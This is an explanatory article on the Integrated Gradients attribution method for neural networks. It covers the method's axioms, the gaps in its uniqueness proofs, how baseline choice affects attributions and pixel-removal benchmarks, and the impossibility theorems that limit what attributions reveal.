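# Integrated Gradients: the baseline problem, noise along the path, and how the method performs in deep layers

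## What Integrated Gradients computes and how attributions are tested

Integrated Gradients (IG) is a method for explaining individual outputs of a neural network. It takes one input, such as a photograph that a classifier has labelled "fireboat", and gives each pixel a number, called an attribution, for its share of the "fireboat" score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), then at Google, presented the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on models for images, text and molecules. The attributions helped them find a flaw in one of these models, a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, such as a protein. Several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. They traced this to the network's architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

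A network is a function F that takes n numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a score. An attribution is a list of n numbers, and the i-th number is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). When people blame an outcome on a cause, they usually compare it with a case in which the cause was absent. Sundararajan and colleagues build this comparison into the definition with a second input x′, the baseline, which represents absence. They use a black image for image inputs and a vector of zeros for text. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a hyperparameter, a setting that the user must choose.

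A layer is one stage of a network's computation, which turns one list of numbers into another using weights learned in training. An activation is one of the numbers that a layer outputs for a particular input. Many networks apply a nonlinear function called the ReLU (rectified linear unit) between layers. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A logit is the raw score that a classifier gives to one class, before the softmax function converts the scores of all classes into probabilities. The gradient of a score gives, for each input number, the rate at which the score changes when that number moves a little and the others stay fixed. A convolutional network is an image model whose layers slide small filters across the picture, with the same weights at every position. VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two standard test models, are convolutional networks. A transformer, the design behind today's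 language models, cuts text into tokens, represents each token by a vector, and mixes information between positions with an operation called attention.

Papers differ on whether F is the logit or the probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), uses the logit, while Sundararajan and colleagues used the probability of the top class in their image experiments. The choice can matter because a probability close to 1 can hardly increase any further.

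### Why one gradient is not enough

The gradient seems like a natural way to attribute a prediction to the input features. In a linear model, F(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the gradient is the list of weights, and practitioners often multiply each weight by the value of its feature to see what drove a prediction. Multiplying a deep network's gradient by its input in the same way is called gradient × input.

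The gradient and gradient × input can both fail on a network with a single ReLU. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 0, the ReLU returns 1, so f is 0. As x rises from 0 to 1, f rises with slope 1. Past that point, 1 − x is negative, so the ReLU returns 0 and f stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient gives x an attribution of 0, and so does gradient × input, since 2 × 0 = 0. But x is the only input, and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1, so x should get all of the credit for that change.

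A region where the output barely changes is called a region of saturation, and such regions occur in real networks as well as toy examples. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, tested for saturation in Inception, a 22-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They scaled the brightness of thirty random images from black (α = 0) to the original (α = 1) and recorded the score of the top class. Every curve flattened, for most images at about α = 0.2. The logits also flattened, so softmax alone does not explain the saturation.

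For example, Inception labelled one of their photographs "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network relied on those areas, the researchers blacked them out. The score rose slightly, to 0.9966, and most of the large gradients still lay outside the camera.

### The integral, and why the attributions add up

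IG also takes gradients at points where the output is still climbing. Draw a straight line from the baseline to the input. Any point on this path has the form x′ + α(x − x′), with α between 0 and 1. Take the gradient at every point, average it over the path, and multiply each entry by the distance that its coordinate has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

For the one-ReLU network with baseline 0 and input 2, the points on the path are 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path, where 2α is below 1, and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the network's output from baseline to input.

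With more than one input the integral also has to divide the credit. Sarpong and Commey work through F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The path runs through the points (α, α), where the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, that is, α. The average of α is 1/2, so x₁ gets 1/2, and by the same sum so does x₂. (Start from the baseline (1, 0) instead and the attributions are 0 and 1, so the choice of baseline does a good deal of the work.)

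In each of these cases the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write g(α) for the output at a point on the path, g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)]

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), on the left and a sum of integrals, one per feature, on the right. Each integral is IGᵢ(x). ReLU networks have kinks where the slope jumps, but a straight line normally crosses only finitely many, so the fundamental theorem of calculus applies on each smooth stretch and the results add up to F(x) − F(x′). The exception is a path that runs along a kink.

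Completeness means that attributions are in the same units as the score. If the baseline's score is close to zero, the attributions sum to approximately F(x) and can be read as shares of it. For one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues report that bonded atom pairs contributed 46% of the predicted score and all other pairs −3%. However, completeness fixes only the total. A method that assigned the entire difference between the input's score and the baseline's to the top-left pixel would also satisfy it, so the 2017 paper uses further axioms to argue for Integrated Gradients' way of dividing that difference.

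A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)], for k = 1, …, m

Each step takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass, which yields the slopes for all n features at once. The method therefore takes about m times as much computation as a plain gradient, regardless of the number of features. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. By completeness, the attributions should sum to F(x) − F(x′), so a large gap between the two suggests that m should be increased.

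For the one-ReLU network, a sum with five steps gives x an attribution of 0.8, and one with 101 steps gives 0.99. A single step gives 0 because the only point in the sum is the input itself, where the function is flat. With a zero baseline, the one-step sum equals gradient × input.

### Scoring attributions when nobody knows the right answer

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) call the automatic evaluation of explanations an unsolved problem because the true attribution of a pixel is unknown. They made synthetic pictures of birds so that they could remove a whole body part and see how the output changed. Tests are needed because the methods disagree a lot. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

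When an attribution does badly in a test, the fault may lie with the attribution, with a model that behaves oddly, or with the way the test altered the data. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of a test that could separate these causes, so they turned to axioms. Other researchers kept running tests, mostly to measure faithfulness, which is how well attributions match what the model does when someone changes or removes the scored parts. The exact definition varies from test to test.

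Deletion removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and tracks how the model's score changes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed and reports the area under the curve. A small area is a good result because it means the probability drops quickly. Deletion is often called pixel-flipping, as in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025). Insertion starts with an empty or blurred canvas and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is a good result.

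Sundararajan and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2016. They removed the top 5,000 pixels (10% of the image) from each of 150 images, 100 pixels at a time. The score fell more when they ranked the pixels by IG than when they used the plain gradient. They warned that the altered images were often unnatural.

Summarizing a pixel-flipping curve by its area can obscure the curve's shape. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review that ran pixel-flipping on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, filled in the removed pixels from their surroundings. Of the three methods compared, IG produced by far the steepest initial fall, but its curve then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, inputs in which small, targeted changes cause a network to fail, and notes that the other two methods did not run into them. A steep early fall may therefore mean that IG found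 the pixels that show the object, or only that it found the pixels whose removal most easily disrupts the network.

Deletion and insertion also suit different kinds of attribution map. Deletion starts at the real image and takes many of its measurements near it, whereas insertion starts at an arbitrary image far from it. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps score well on deletion, and spread-out maps score well on insertion because they add useful secondary detail early. The paper prefers deletion, the test on which its own method scores best.

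Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, put the two together in a measure they call DiffID, the difference between insertion and deletion:

ψ(x, δ) = F(Ins(x, 1 − δ)) − F(Del(x, δ))

Here Ins(x, 1 − δ) is an image that contains only the fraction 1 − δ of pixels with the highest attributions, and Del(x, δ) is the original image without the fraction δ of pixels with the highest attributions. The paper's text has "least salient" for the pixels Del removes, but this must be an error, because removing the lowest-ranked δ would leave exactly the highest-ranked 1 − δ. The two images would then be identical and every method would score zero. DiffID compares two images that keep the same number of original pixels, one from the top of the ranking and one from the bottom, and a wide gap is a good result. The overall score is the area under ψ as δ runs from 0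 to 1. Because both images lose the same number of pixels, Yang and colleagues expect the subtraction to cancel some of the harm from unnatural inputs, though they do not claim that it cancels all of it.

Their insertion and deletion results conflict, which is one reason to want a combined score. On ResNet-34, over 50,000 ImageNet images, IG scored 0.489 for insertion, well above the 0.355 for random attributions. For deletion, where lower is better, IG scored 0.425, worse than the 0.356 for random attributions. The 0.425 could be a copying error, since the same table also gives it as IG's insertion score on VGG-16. But such conflicts are not rare. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* starts from the finding that different pixel-removal tests rank the methods in conflicting orders.

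A more direct test is to change one feature at a time, measure how far the output moves, and correlate these effects with the attributions. Inside a network, the change is often made by activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input. The measured effects are facts about the model, but they do not always add up to the total change in output. In the earlier example of x₁x₂ at (1, 1), setting either input to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the two effects sum to 2 even though the total change is only 1. With two redundant features, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the effects sum to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues criticized removal-based scores for this in 2016. The mismatch also means that attributions can satisfy completeness and still differ in size from every effect they are supposed to predict.

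Localisation tests compare a map with human annotations of where the object is, without changing the image. In the pointing game, which Petsiuk and colleagues also ran, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the object's box. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes a finer measure, relevance mass accuracy, which is the sum of attributions inside the object's outline divided by the sum over the whole image. These tests can penalise a correct map. If a network recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful map has to include the road, which is outside the box. Sundararajan and colleagues found a likely example in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, where IG assigned attribution to pixels on the leaf.

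### Removal tests have a baseline too

The network expects a number in every position, so any test that removes pixels must put something in their place, and that replacement is a baseline too. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a different baseline for each of their two tests, for sensible reasons, though other choices are possible. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because on a plain canvas the outline of the inserted region can itself look like an object. An oval patch, for example, might look like a balloon. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from what surrounds it.

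The choice of replacement value matters for IG in particular, as a linear model shows. Replacing pixel i with the value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), so the output falls fastest when the test replaces pixels in descending order of that quantity. IG with baseline x′ assigns pixel i the attribution wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). The two expressions are the same when the baseline equals the replacement value, so no method can then beat IG on this test, but with a different baseline another method can do better.

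Two pixels are enough to see it happen. Let the weights be 1 and 2 and the brightnesses 0.9 and 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and mid-grey is 0.5. From a black baseline the attributions are 0.9 and 1.0, so the second pixel goes first. From a grey baseline they are 0.4 and 0, so the first pixel goes first. Score each order by adding up the outputs after each removal, lower being better:

| Attributions computed from | Test removes pixels to black | Test removes pixels to grey |
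|---|---|---|
| Black baseline | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Grey baseline | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Each version of IG scores best on the test that replaces removed pixels with the colour of its own baseline. If a paper replaces pixels with grey and reports that a grey baseline beats a black one, the result is at least partly due to the matching colours. The 2016 experiment may have favoured IG in the same way, since IG used a black baseline there and the paper had earlier removed parts of the camera picture by setting them to black.

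In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that for linear models, IG, gradient × input and two perturbation methods tie for first place when pixels are replaced with zero (black). (Their appendix gives IG half the correct value, which breaks completeness but doesn't change the ranking.) They then consider a test that adds random noise to a pixel instead of replacing it. The result now depends only on the weights, and they name the plain gradient as the best method. However, their noise is positive on average, so the model's output would fall fastest if noise were added first to the pixels with the smallest weights, the reverse of the gradient's order. Either way, IG is no longer guaranteed to tie for first place, even though the model and the attributions haven't changed.

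There is no such neat proof for deep networks, so Picard and colleagues ran experiments. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet images, and repeated the deletion test with 11 replacements for the deleted pixels, including black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement. Insertion gave steadier rankings on this network because about 80% of its score came from images far from anything in the training data. This suggests that the test mostly measures how quickly a method's top-ranked pixels make the image resemble the training data.

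Studies disagree on whether subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score makes rankings consistent. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Bluecher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) uses this difference, which is essentially the same as DiffID, and reports consistent rankings across 40 ways of hiding pixels. Picard and colleagues tried it with 10 replacements and 12 methods and found that the rankings still changed. They think the results differ because the earlier study used milder replacements, which leave more of the image's information in place. If they are right, the subtraction helps only when the test does not remove very much information.

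Another proposed remedy is to retrain the network on images with missing pixels, so that such images no longer differ from its training data. Yang and colleagues object that retraining produces a different model from the one the attributions were supposed to explain.

Picard and colleagues prefer to keep the network and change the replacement. When they gave ResNet-50 images made only of a standard replacement, it still predicted a class with high confidence for some of them, so several of these replacements are not empty to the network. For each network, they therefore search for an image that brings the activations entering the last layer as close to zero as possible. This removes more information than the usual choices while staying closer to the training data. The images they made for nine networks differed greatly from one another.

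## What the axioms guarantee and what they leave open

The axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues turned to are properties that, in their view, any attribution method ought to have. Their 2017 paper uses six:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however different their layers are.
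- Dummy, or sensitivity(b): a feature that the function does not depend on gets an attribution of zero.
- Linearity: the attributions for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G.
- Completeness: the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′).
- Symmetry: suppose that swapping two features never changes the output. If they also share the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

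IG satisfies all six. The plain gradient fails the first, because it gives x no credit in the one-ReLU network. Two other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), fail implementation invariance. Both pass the output score backwards through the network, one layer at a time. DeepLIFT replaces each slope with a ratio: the change in a unit's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in what enters the unit. Such ratios do not obey the chain rule, so the result depends on how the network arranges its steps. The 2017 paper illustrates this with two small networks:

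f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g both return 0 when x₁ is below 1 and agree everywhere else, so they compute the same function. At the input (3, 1), both output 1. With baseline (0, 0), IG attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks, while DeepLIFT gives the same attributions for f but 2 and −1 for g. This difference counts against DeepLIFT if the aim is to explain the function, but less so if the aim is to explain how a particular network computes it.

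### The path decides the split

IG belongs to a family of path methods. Let γ(t) be any route that leaves the baseline at t = 0 and reaches the input at t = 1. The attribution of feature i along this route is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point γ(t)] × γᵢ′(t) dt

On the straight line, γᵢ′(t) is always xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the formula reduces to IG. Other paths also satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom, but they can produce very different attributions.

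In the earlier example, F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight-line path attributes 1/2 to each feature. Suppose the path instead moves x₁ to 1 first, and then x₂. While x₁ moves, x₂ is 0, so the slope with respect to x₁ is 0 and x₁ gets an attribution of 0. While x₂ moves, x₁ is 1, so the slope with respect to x₂ is 1 and x₂ gets an attribution of 1. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows this geometrically. When the path is drawn in the unit square, the attribution to x₁ is the area under it and the attribution to x₂ is the area above it, so a suitable curve can produce any split.

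One can also average attributions over several paths. In the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, the n features are switched one at a time from their baseline values to their input values. Each feature's attribution is the change in output when it is switched, averaged over all n! orders. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, builds on this idea.

IG and the Shapley value agree on x₁x₂ but not on x₁x₂². With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the output of x₁x₂² stays at 0 until both features have switched to 1, so the feature that switches second gets all the credit. The Shapley value averages this credit over the two orders, which gives each feature 1/2. IG averages the slopes along the straight line of points (α, α) from baseline to input. The slope is α² with respect to x₁ and 2α² with respect to x₂, so IG gives them 1/3 and 2/3.

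Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the general rule that, for a product of powers with a zero baseline, IG divides the output in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the features that appear. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101, and they consider the equal split naive. But IG's answer depends on how the features are encoded. If the network in the earlier example received u = x₂² instead of x₂, the function would be x₁u and IG would give each feature half. The Shapley value would stay the same because it uses only each feature's baseline and input values.

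Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with the Shapley value on min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), again with a zero baseline. IG attributes the whole output to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line, even though setting x₂ to 0 would also bring the output down to 0. The Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective and object more firmly to the amount of computation the Shapley value requires. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and switching them from baseline to input one at a time, in a single order, takes 10,000 calls to the network. The half-switched images may also look unlike anything in the training data.

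*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues formally that methods satisfying the 2017 axioms tend to produce similar attributions, but the min example shows that their attributions can still differ widely.

### The gap in the uniqueness proof

The 2017 paper defends the straight-line path in two steps, both of which turned out to have gaps. It first claims that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and then that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

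The first step relies on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about sharing costs. In his setting, F(x) is the cost of a project that meets the demands x₁, …, xₙ, and the attributions are the participants' shares of that cost. The cost starts at zero and never falls when demand rises, and no share is negative. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that neural networks do not meet these conditions. A network's output can fall when an input rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Allowing negative attributions also allows paths that double back, which Friedman's setting rules out.

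The 2017 claim is false if "path methods" means monotone ones, as it does in Friedman's theorem. For F = x₁x₂, a counterexample is the path that goes from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), then raises x₁ to 1, and then x₂. The loop adds −1 to x₁'s attribution and 1 to x₂'s, and the last two moves add 0 and 1, so the final attributions are −1 and 2. They sum to 1, and the method satisfies all four axioms in the first step. But x₁ gets a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the output. No average over monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, could give this result.

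Lundstrom and colleagues close the gap with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that if F never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input, no attribution is negative. For smooth functions, they prove that a method satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. A smooth F has bounded slopes between baseline and input, so adding a steep enough linear function makes it non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem then covers the sum, and linearity lets them subtract the part they added. They extend the result to networks with ReLU and max units, if the paths do not run along the kinks. They leave open whether the original axioms, without the new one, would at least restrict methods to averages of paths of some kind.

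The repaired theorem still allows the Shapley value and every single monotone path, so the choice of the straight line rests on the second step. That step is weak because the symmetry axiom covers only pairs of features that equal each other in both the input and the baseline. The 2017 proof uses an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, where every pair matches, but most pixels in a photograph differ in brightness. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that preserves symmetry but is straight only when two features match, and bends otherwise. They acknowledge that it is artificial and see no reason to use it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proposes a method for practical use that adapts its path to the model, and its appendix proves that this method also preserves symmetry.

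Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix the second step by adding an axiom: attributions must stay the same when a feature's units change and the model is adjusted to match, as when a temperature is converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. One can then rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. Since all the features now have the same start and end values, symmetry requires them to move together, which makes the path straight.

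This result assumes a single monotone path, which excludes the Shapley value because it averages over many paths. To exclude such averages by axiom instead of by assumption, they turn to other axioms, including proportionality. This axiom requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the features' values. They concede that proportionality looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining networks, and they doubt that any one attribution method is best for every purpose.

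### An argument from turning the axes

*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers another argument for the straight line. Apollo was using IG to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. The activations in a hidden layer form a vector, and the layer has no obvious natural axes. We can therefore rotate the axes so that the first one points from the baseline to the activation vector. Every other coordinate then has the same value at both points. The post adds an axiom that, in this case, the first coordinate should get all the credit and the others none.

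The straight line satisfies this axiom because it runs along the first axis. A bent path leaves that axis, and the post sketches a function for which another coordinate then receives credit.

The argument assumes that Friedman's theorem covers neural networks, which requires non-decreasing positivity or a similar condition. It also assumes that the path stays the same curve when the axes are rotated. If the Shapley value is recomputed in the new coordinates, it too gives all the attribution to the first coordinate, because that is the only one that changes. The straight line does have the advantage of being the same curve whatever the axes, whereas the paths that the Shapley value averages over change with them.

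One commenter on the post saw no reason to care about the slope at the baseline and did not think completeness was desirable. The reply was that attributions without a bound of this kind are hardly attributions. Another commenter asked whether IG is slower than setting a feature to its baseline value. It is slower for one pair of features. For all pairs between two layers of d features each, resetting features takes about d² forward passes, while IG takes about d × (number of steps) pairs of forward and backward passes.

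### What a complete and linear attribution can hide

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that completeness limits what an attribution can reveal about how the output changes when one feature moves a little from its present value. Questions of this kind include whether a higher credit score would help a loan applicant and whether an X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark. People do use attributions to answer them. The paper cites a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

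Three functions of a single feature show what can go wrong. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Near x = 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + \|x − 0.5\| | 1 | 1 | rising | 0 |
| 1.5 − \|x − 0.5\| | 1 | 1 | falling | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | flat | 0 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal F(1) − F(0). This difference is 0 for all three functions, so every complete method gives each of them an attribution of 0. That value alone doesn't show whether raising x would increase the output, decrease it or leave it unchanged.

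The theorem extends this to models with many features. It has four premises:

1. The method is complete.
2. The method is linear in the following sense: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it alone.
3. The question concerns moves of up to some distance δ in either direction, and the feature's baseline value lies outside that range. (If the method averages over many baselines, some of them must lie outside.)
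4. The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour that the user might ask about within the range, it must contain models that behave that way there and follow any continuous two-piece linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify when the behaviour in question is itself piecewise linear. Linear models do not.

Under these premises, for any behaviour within the range and any number φ, the class contains a model with that behaviour whose attribution for the feature is φ. The proof uses models that depend on only one feature. For these models, completeness and linearity make the attribution equal to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. The model can be changed outside the range so that this difference equals φ.

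Therefore, no rule for reading attributions can reliably distinguish between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. A rule's worst-case success rate on rising models and its worst-case success rate on falling models add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip.

This is a worst case over a class of models, and training might rarely produce the models that cause it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study an average case, using the functions f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have different signs between 25% and 50% of the time. Their stated conditions on the baseline don't guarantee this. For example, a single baseline at 0.9 with n = 2 meets the conditions, but the signs differ less than 1% of the time. The bound does hold if the baselines meet those conditions and also average zero.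 For IG with a single baseline at 0, the signs differ about 15% of the time when n = 2, rising towards 34% as n grows.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether attributions could predict which direction of change raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, the plain gradient and two other methods that use only the network's behavior near the input sometimes did much better. On the images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to random guessing, including those that don't satisfy completeness, so completeness cannot fully explain the poor results there.

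Bilodeau and colleagues identify cases where such questions can still be answered. If the model is linear, all of these methods describe it correctly. For a small enough change, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger changes, they recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. In one example with ten features and a limit on how steep the model can be, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that react to a watermark, with no false alarms. The required number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this would not work pixel by pixel on a whole photograph.

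The theorem does not rule out using attributions for comparisons with the baseline itself. In a model that adds up functions of single features, IG gives each feature exactly the change in output that would result from returning it to its baseline value. This no longer holds when features interact, as the earlier x₁x₂ example showed.

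## The baseline problem

IG attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), so they explain why the network's output for the input differs from its output for the baseline. Changing the baseline therefore changes what the attributions explain. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant probably wants to know what set it apart from the applications the model accepted, and *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) suggests using those accepted applications as baselines. Hentschel also considers a model that predicts a newborn girl's adult height. One could compare her prediction with those for all newborns, or only with those for girls. If every baseline is a girl, the child's sex gets an attribution of zero, however heavily the model relies on it.

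Image classifiers rarely have such an obvious baseline, and the common choice is all zeros, which usually means a black image. When Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee examined this choice in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, there was little research on how the baseline affects the results, although the 2017 paper had suggested using random noise instead of black.

### Why a black baseline ignores black pixels

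IG multiplies each feature's average slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets an attribution of zero. For example, F(x) = 1 − x has a slope of −1 everywhere and an output of 1 at x = 0. For that input, the attribution is (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0 with baseline 0 and (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 with baseline 1. Both are right. Since x is the only feature, its attribution should equal the change in output from baseline to input, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

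Reading an attribution of zero as "this feature did not matter" can be a mistake, because a feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, but with a baseline of zeros it gets no attribution. A black baseline likewise gives no attribution to black pixels, even when they make up the object. When Sturmfels and colleagues applied IG to a photograph of a killer whale, the map left out the black parts of the whale. Every other single-colour baseline also gives no attribution to pixels of its own colour.

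Pixels close to the baseline colour also get less attribution for the same average slope. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a pixel of brightness 0.1 needs an average slope nine times as steep as a pixel of brightness 0.9 to get the same attribution from a black baseline. A feature equal to its baseline value gets zero attribution along any monotone path, including the straight line, because its value never changes along the path. The Shapley value also gives such a feature zero attribution, since switching it to its baseline value cannot change the output.

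The 2017 paper acknowledges this behaviour, which follows from using the baseline to represent absence, since an absent feature should get no credit. That is reasonable if black means that nothing is there. But black pixels can carry information even in white handwriting on a black background, where the gaps on the left side of a 3 distinguish it from an 8.

### Inverted, blurred and random images

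The maximum distance baseline avoids the blind spot by moving every pixel as far as possible from its current value. Pixels darker than mid-grey become white and all others become black, so every difference is at least half of the full range. The result is a harsh negative of the photograph, in which the object's outline is often still visible. Sturmfels and colleagues object that such a picture does not represent missing information. An attribution computed from it explains why the network's output differs between the photograph and its negative, which people rarely want to know.

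A heavily blurred copy of the image comes closer to what people mean by missing information. Using it as the baseline assumes that whatever survives the blur needs no explanation. Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change when the image is blurred, so they get little credit. For example, take a row of six pixels with brightnesses 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours, except at the two ends, gives a baseline of 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1. Only the two middle pixels differ from the baseline, so IG can give credit to the edge of a white object but not to its interior. A stronger blur widens the band of pixels that can get credit, and the user has to choose its strength.

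A random noise baseline isn't biased towards any particular colour. But if each baseline pixel takes a uniformly random brightness between 0 and 1, some will be close to the brightness of the corresponding input pixel. For most pixels, the chance of being within 0.05 is 10%, so a single noise baseline gives almost no attribution to some scattered pixels, and which pixels these are changes with each new noise image.

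The noise can also follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the image, with a width σ that the user sets. When σ is small, the baseline is a slightly grainy version of the image, and the network's output for it is probably about the same. If so, completeness means that the pixel attributions sum to nearly zero. When σ is very large and the noise stays within the valid range of brightness, the baseline approaches uniform noise.

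### Averaging over many baselines

The gaps that random baselines leave can be smoothed out by computing IG from many of them and averaging the results. This replaces the single baseline with a distribution D of possible baselines. Erion and colleagues call the method Expected Gradients:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)]

Here E is the average over baselines x′ drawn from D and values of α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The method estimates this average by repeatedly sampling one baseline and one point on the path from that baseline to the input, so it doesn't have to follow a whole path for each baseline. The attributions now sum to F(x) minus the average output over D.

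For F(x) = 1 − x at x = 0, with baselines spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average output is 1/2, so x gets an attribution of 1/2. The blind spot at 0 has gone. But in a linear model, averaging over baselines gives exactly the same result as IG from the average baseline. With uniform noise the average is mid-grey, so mid-grey pixels now get zero. With Gaussian noise centred on the image, the average baseline is the image itself, and every pixel gets approximately zero. (The match would be exact if the noise did not have to stay between black and white.)

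When attributions are averaged over baselines, a feature at its average value can still get a nonzero attribution if the model is nonlinear. For example, if F(x) = |x − 0.5| and the baselines are uniform on [0, 1], x = 0.5 gets −0.25, because the output is 0 and the average output over the baselines is 0.25. In a linear model the feature would get zero, so averaging doesn't remove the blind spot there.

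Erion and colleagues' version of Expected Gradients draws its baselines from the training data. An attribution then explains why the output differs from the network's average output for training examples. This avoids the assumption, built into the noise baselines, that neighbouring pixels are independent, and every baseline is the kind of image the network was trained on. The points between two photographs are still blends of both, and Sturmfels and colleagues note that these don't belong to the training distribution either. They also found that with equal numbers of samples, Expected Gradients was further from satisfying completeness than IG.

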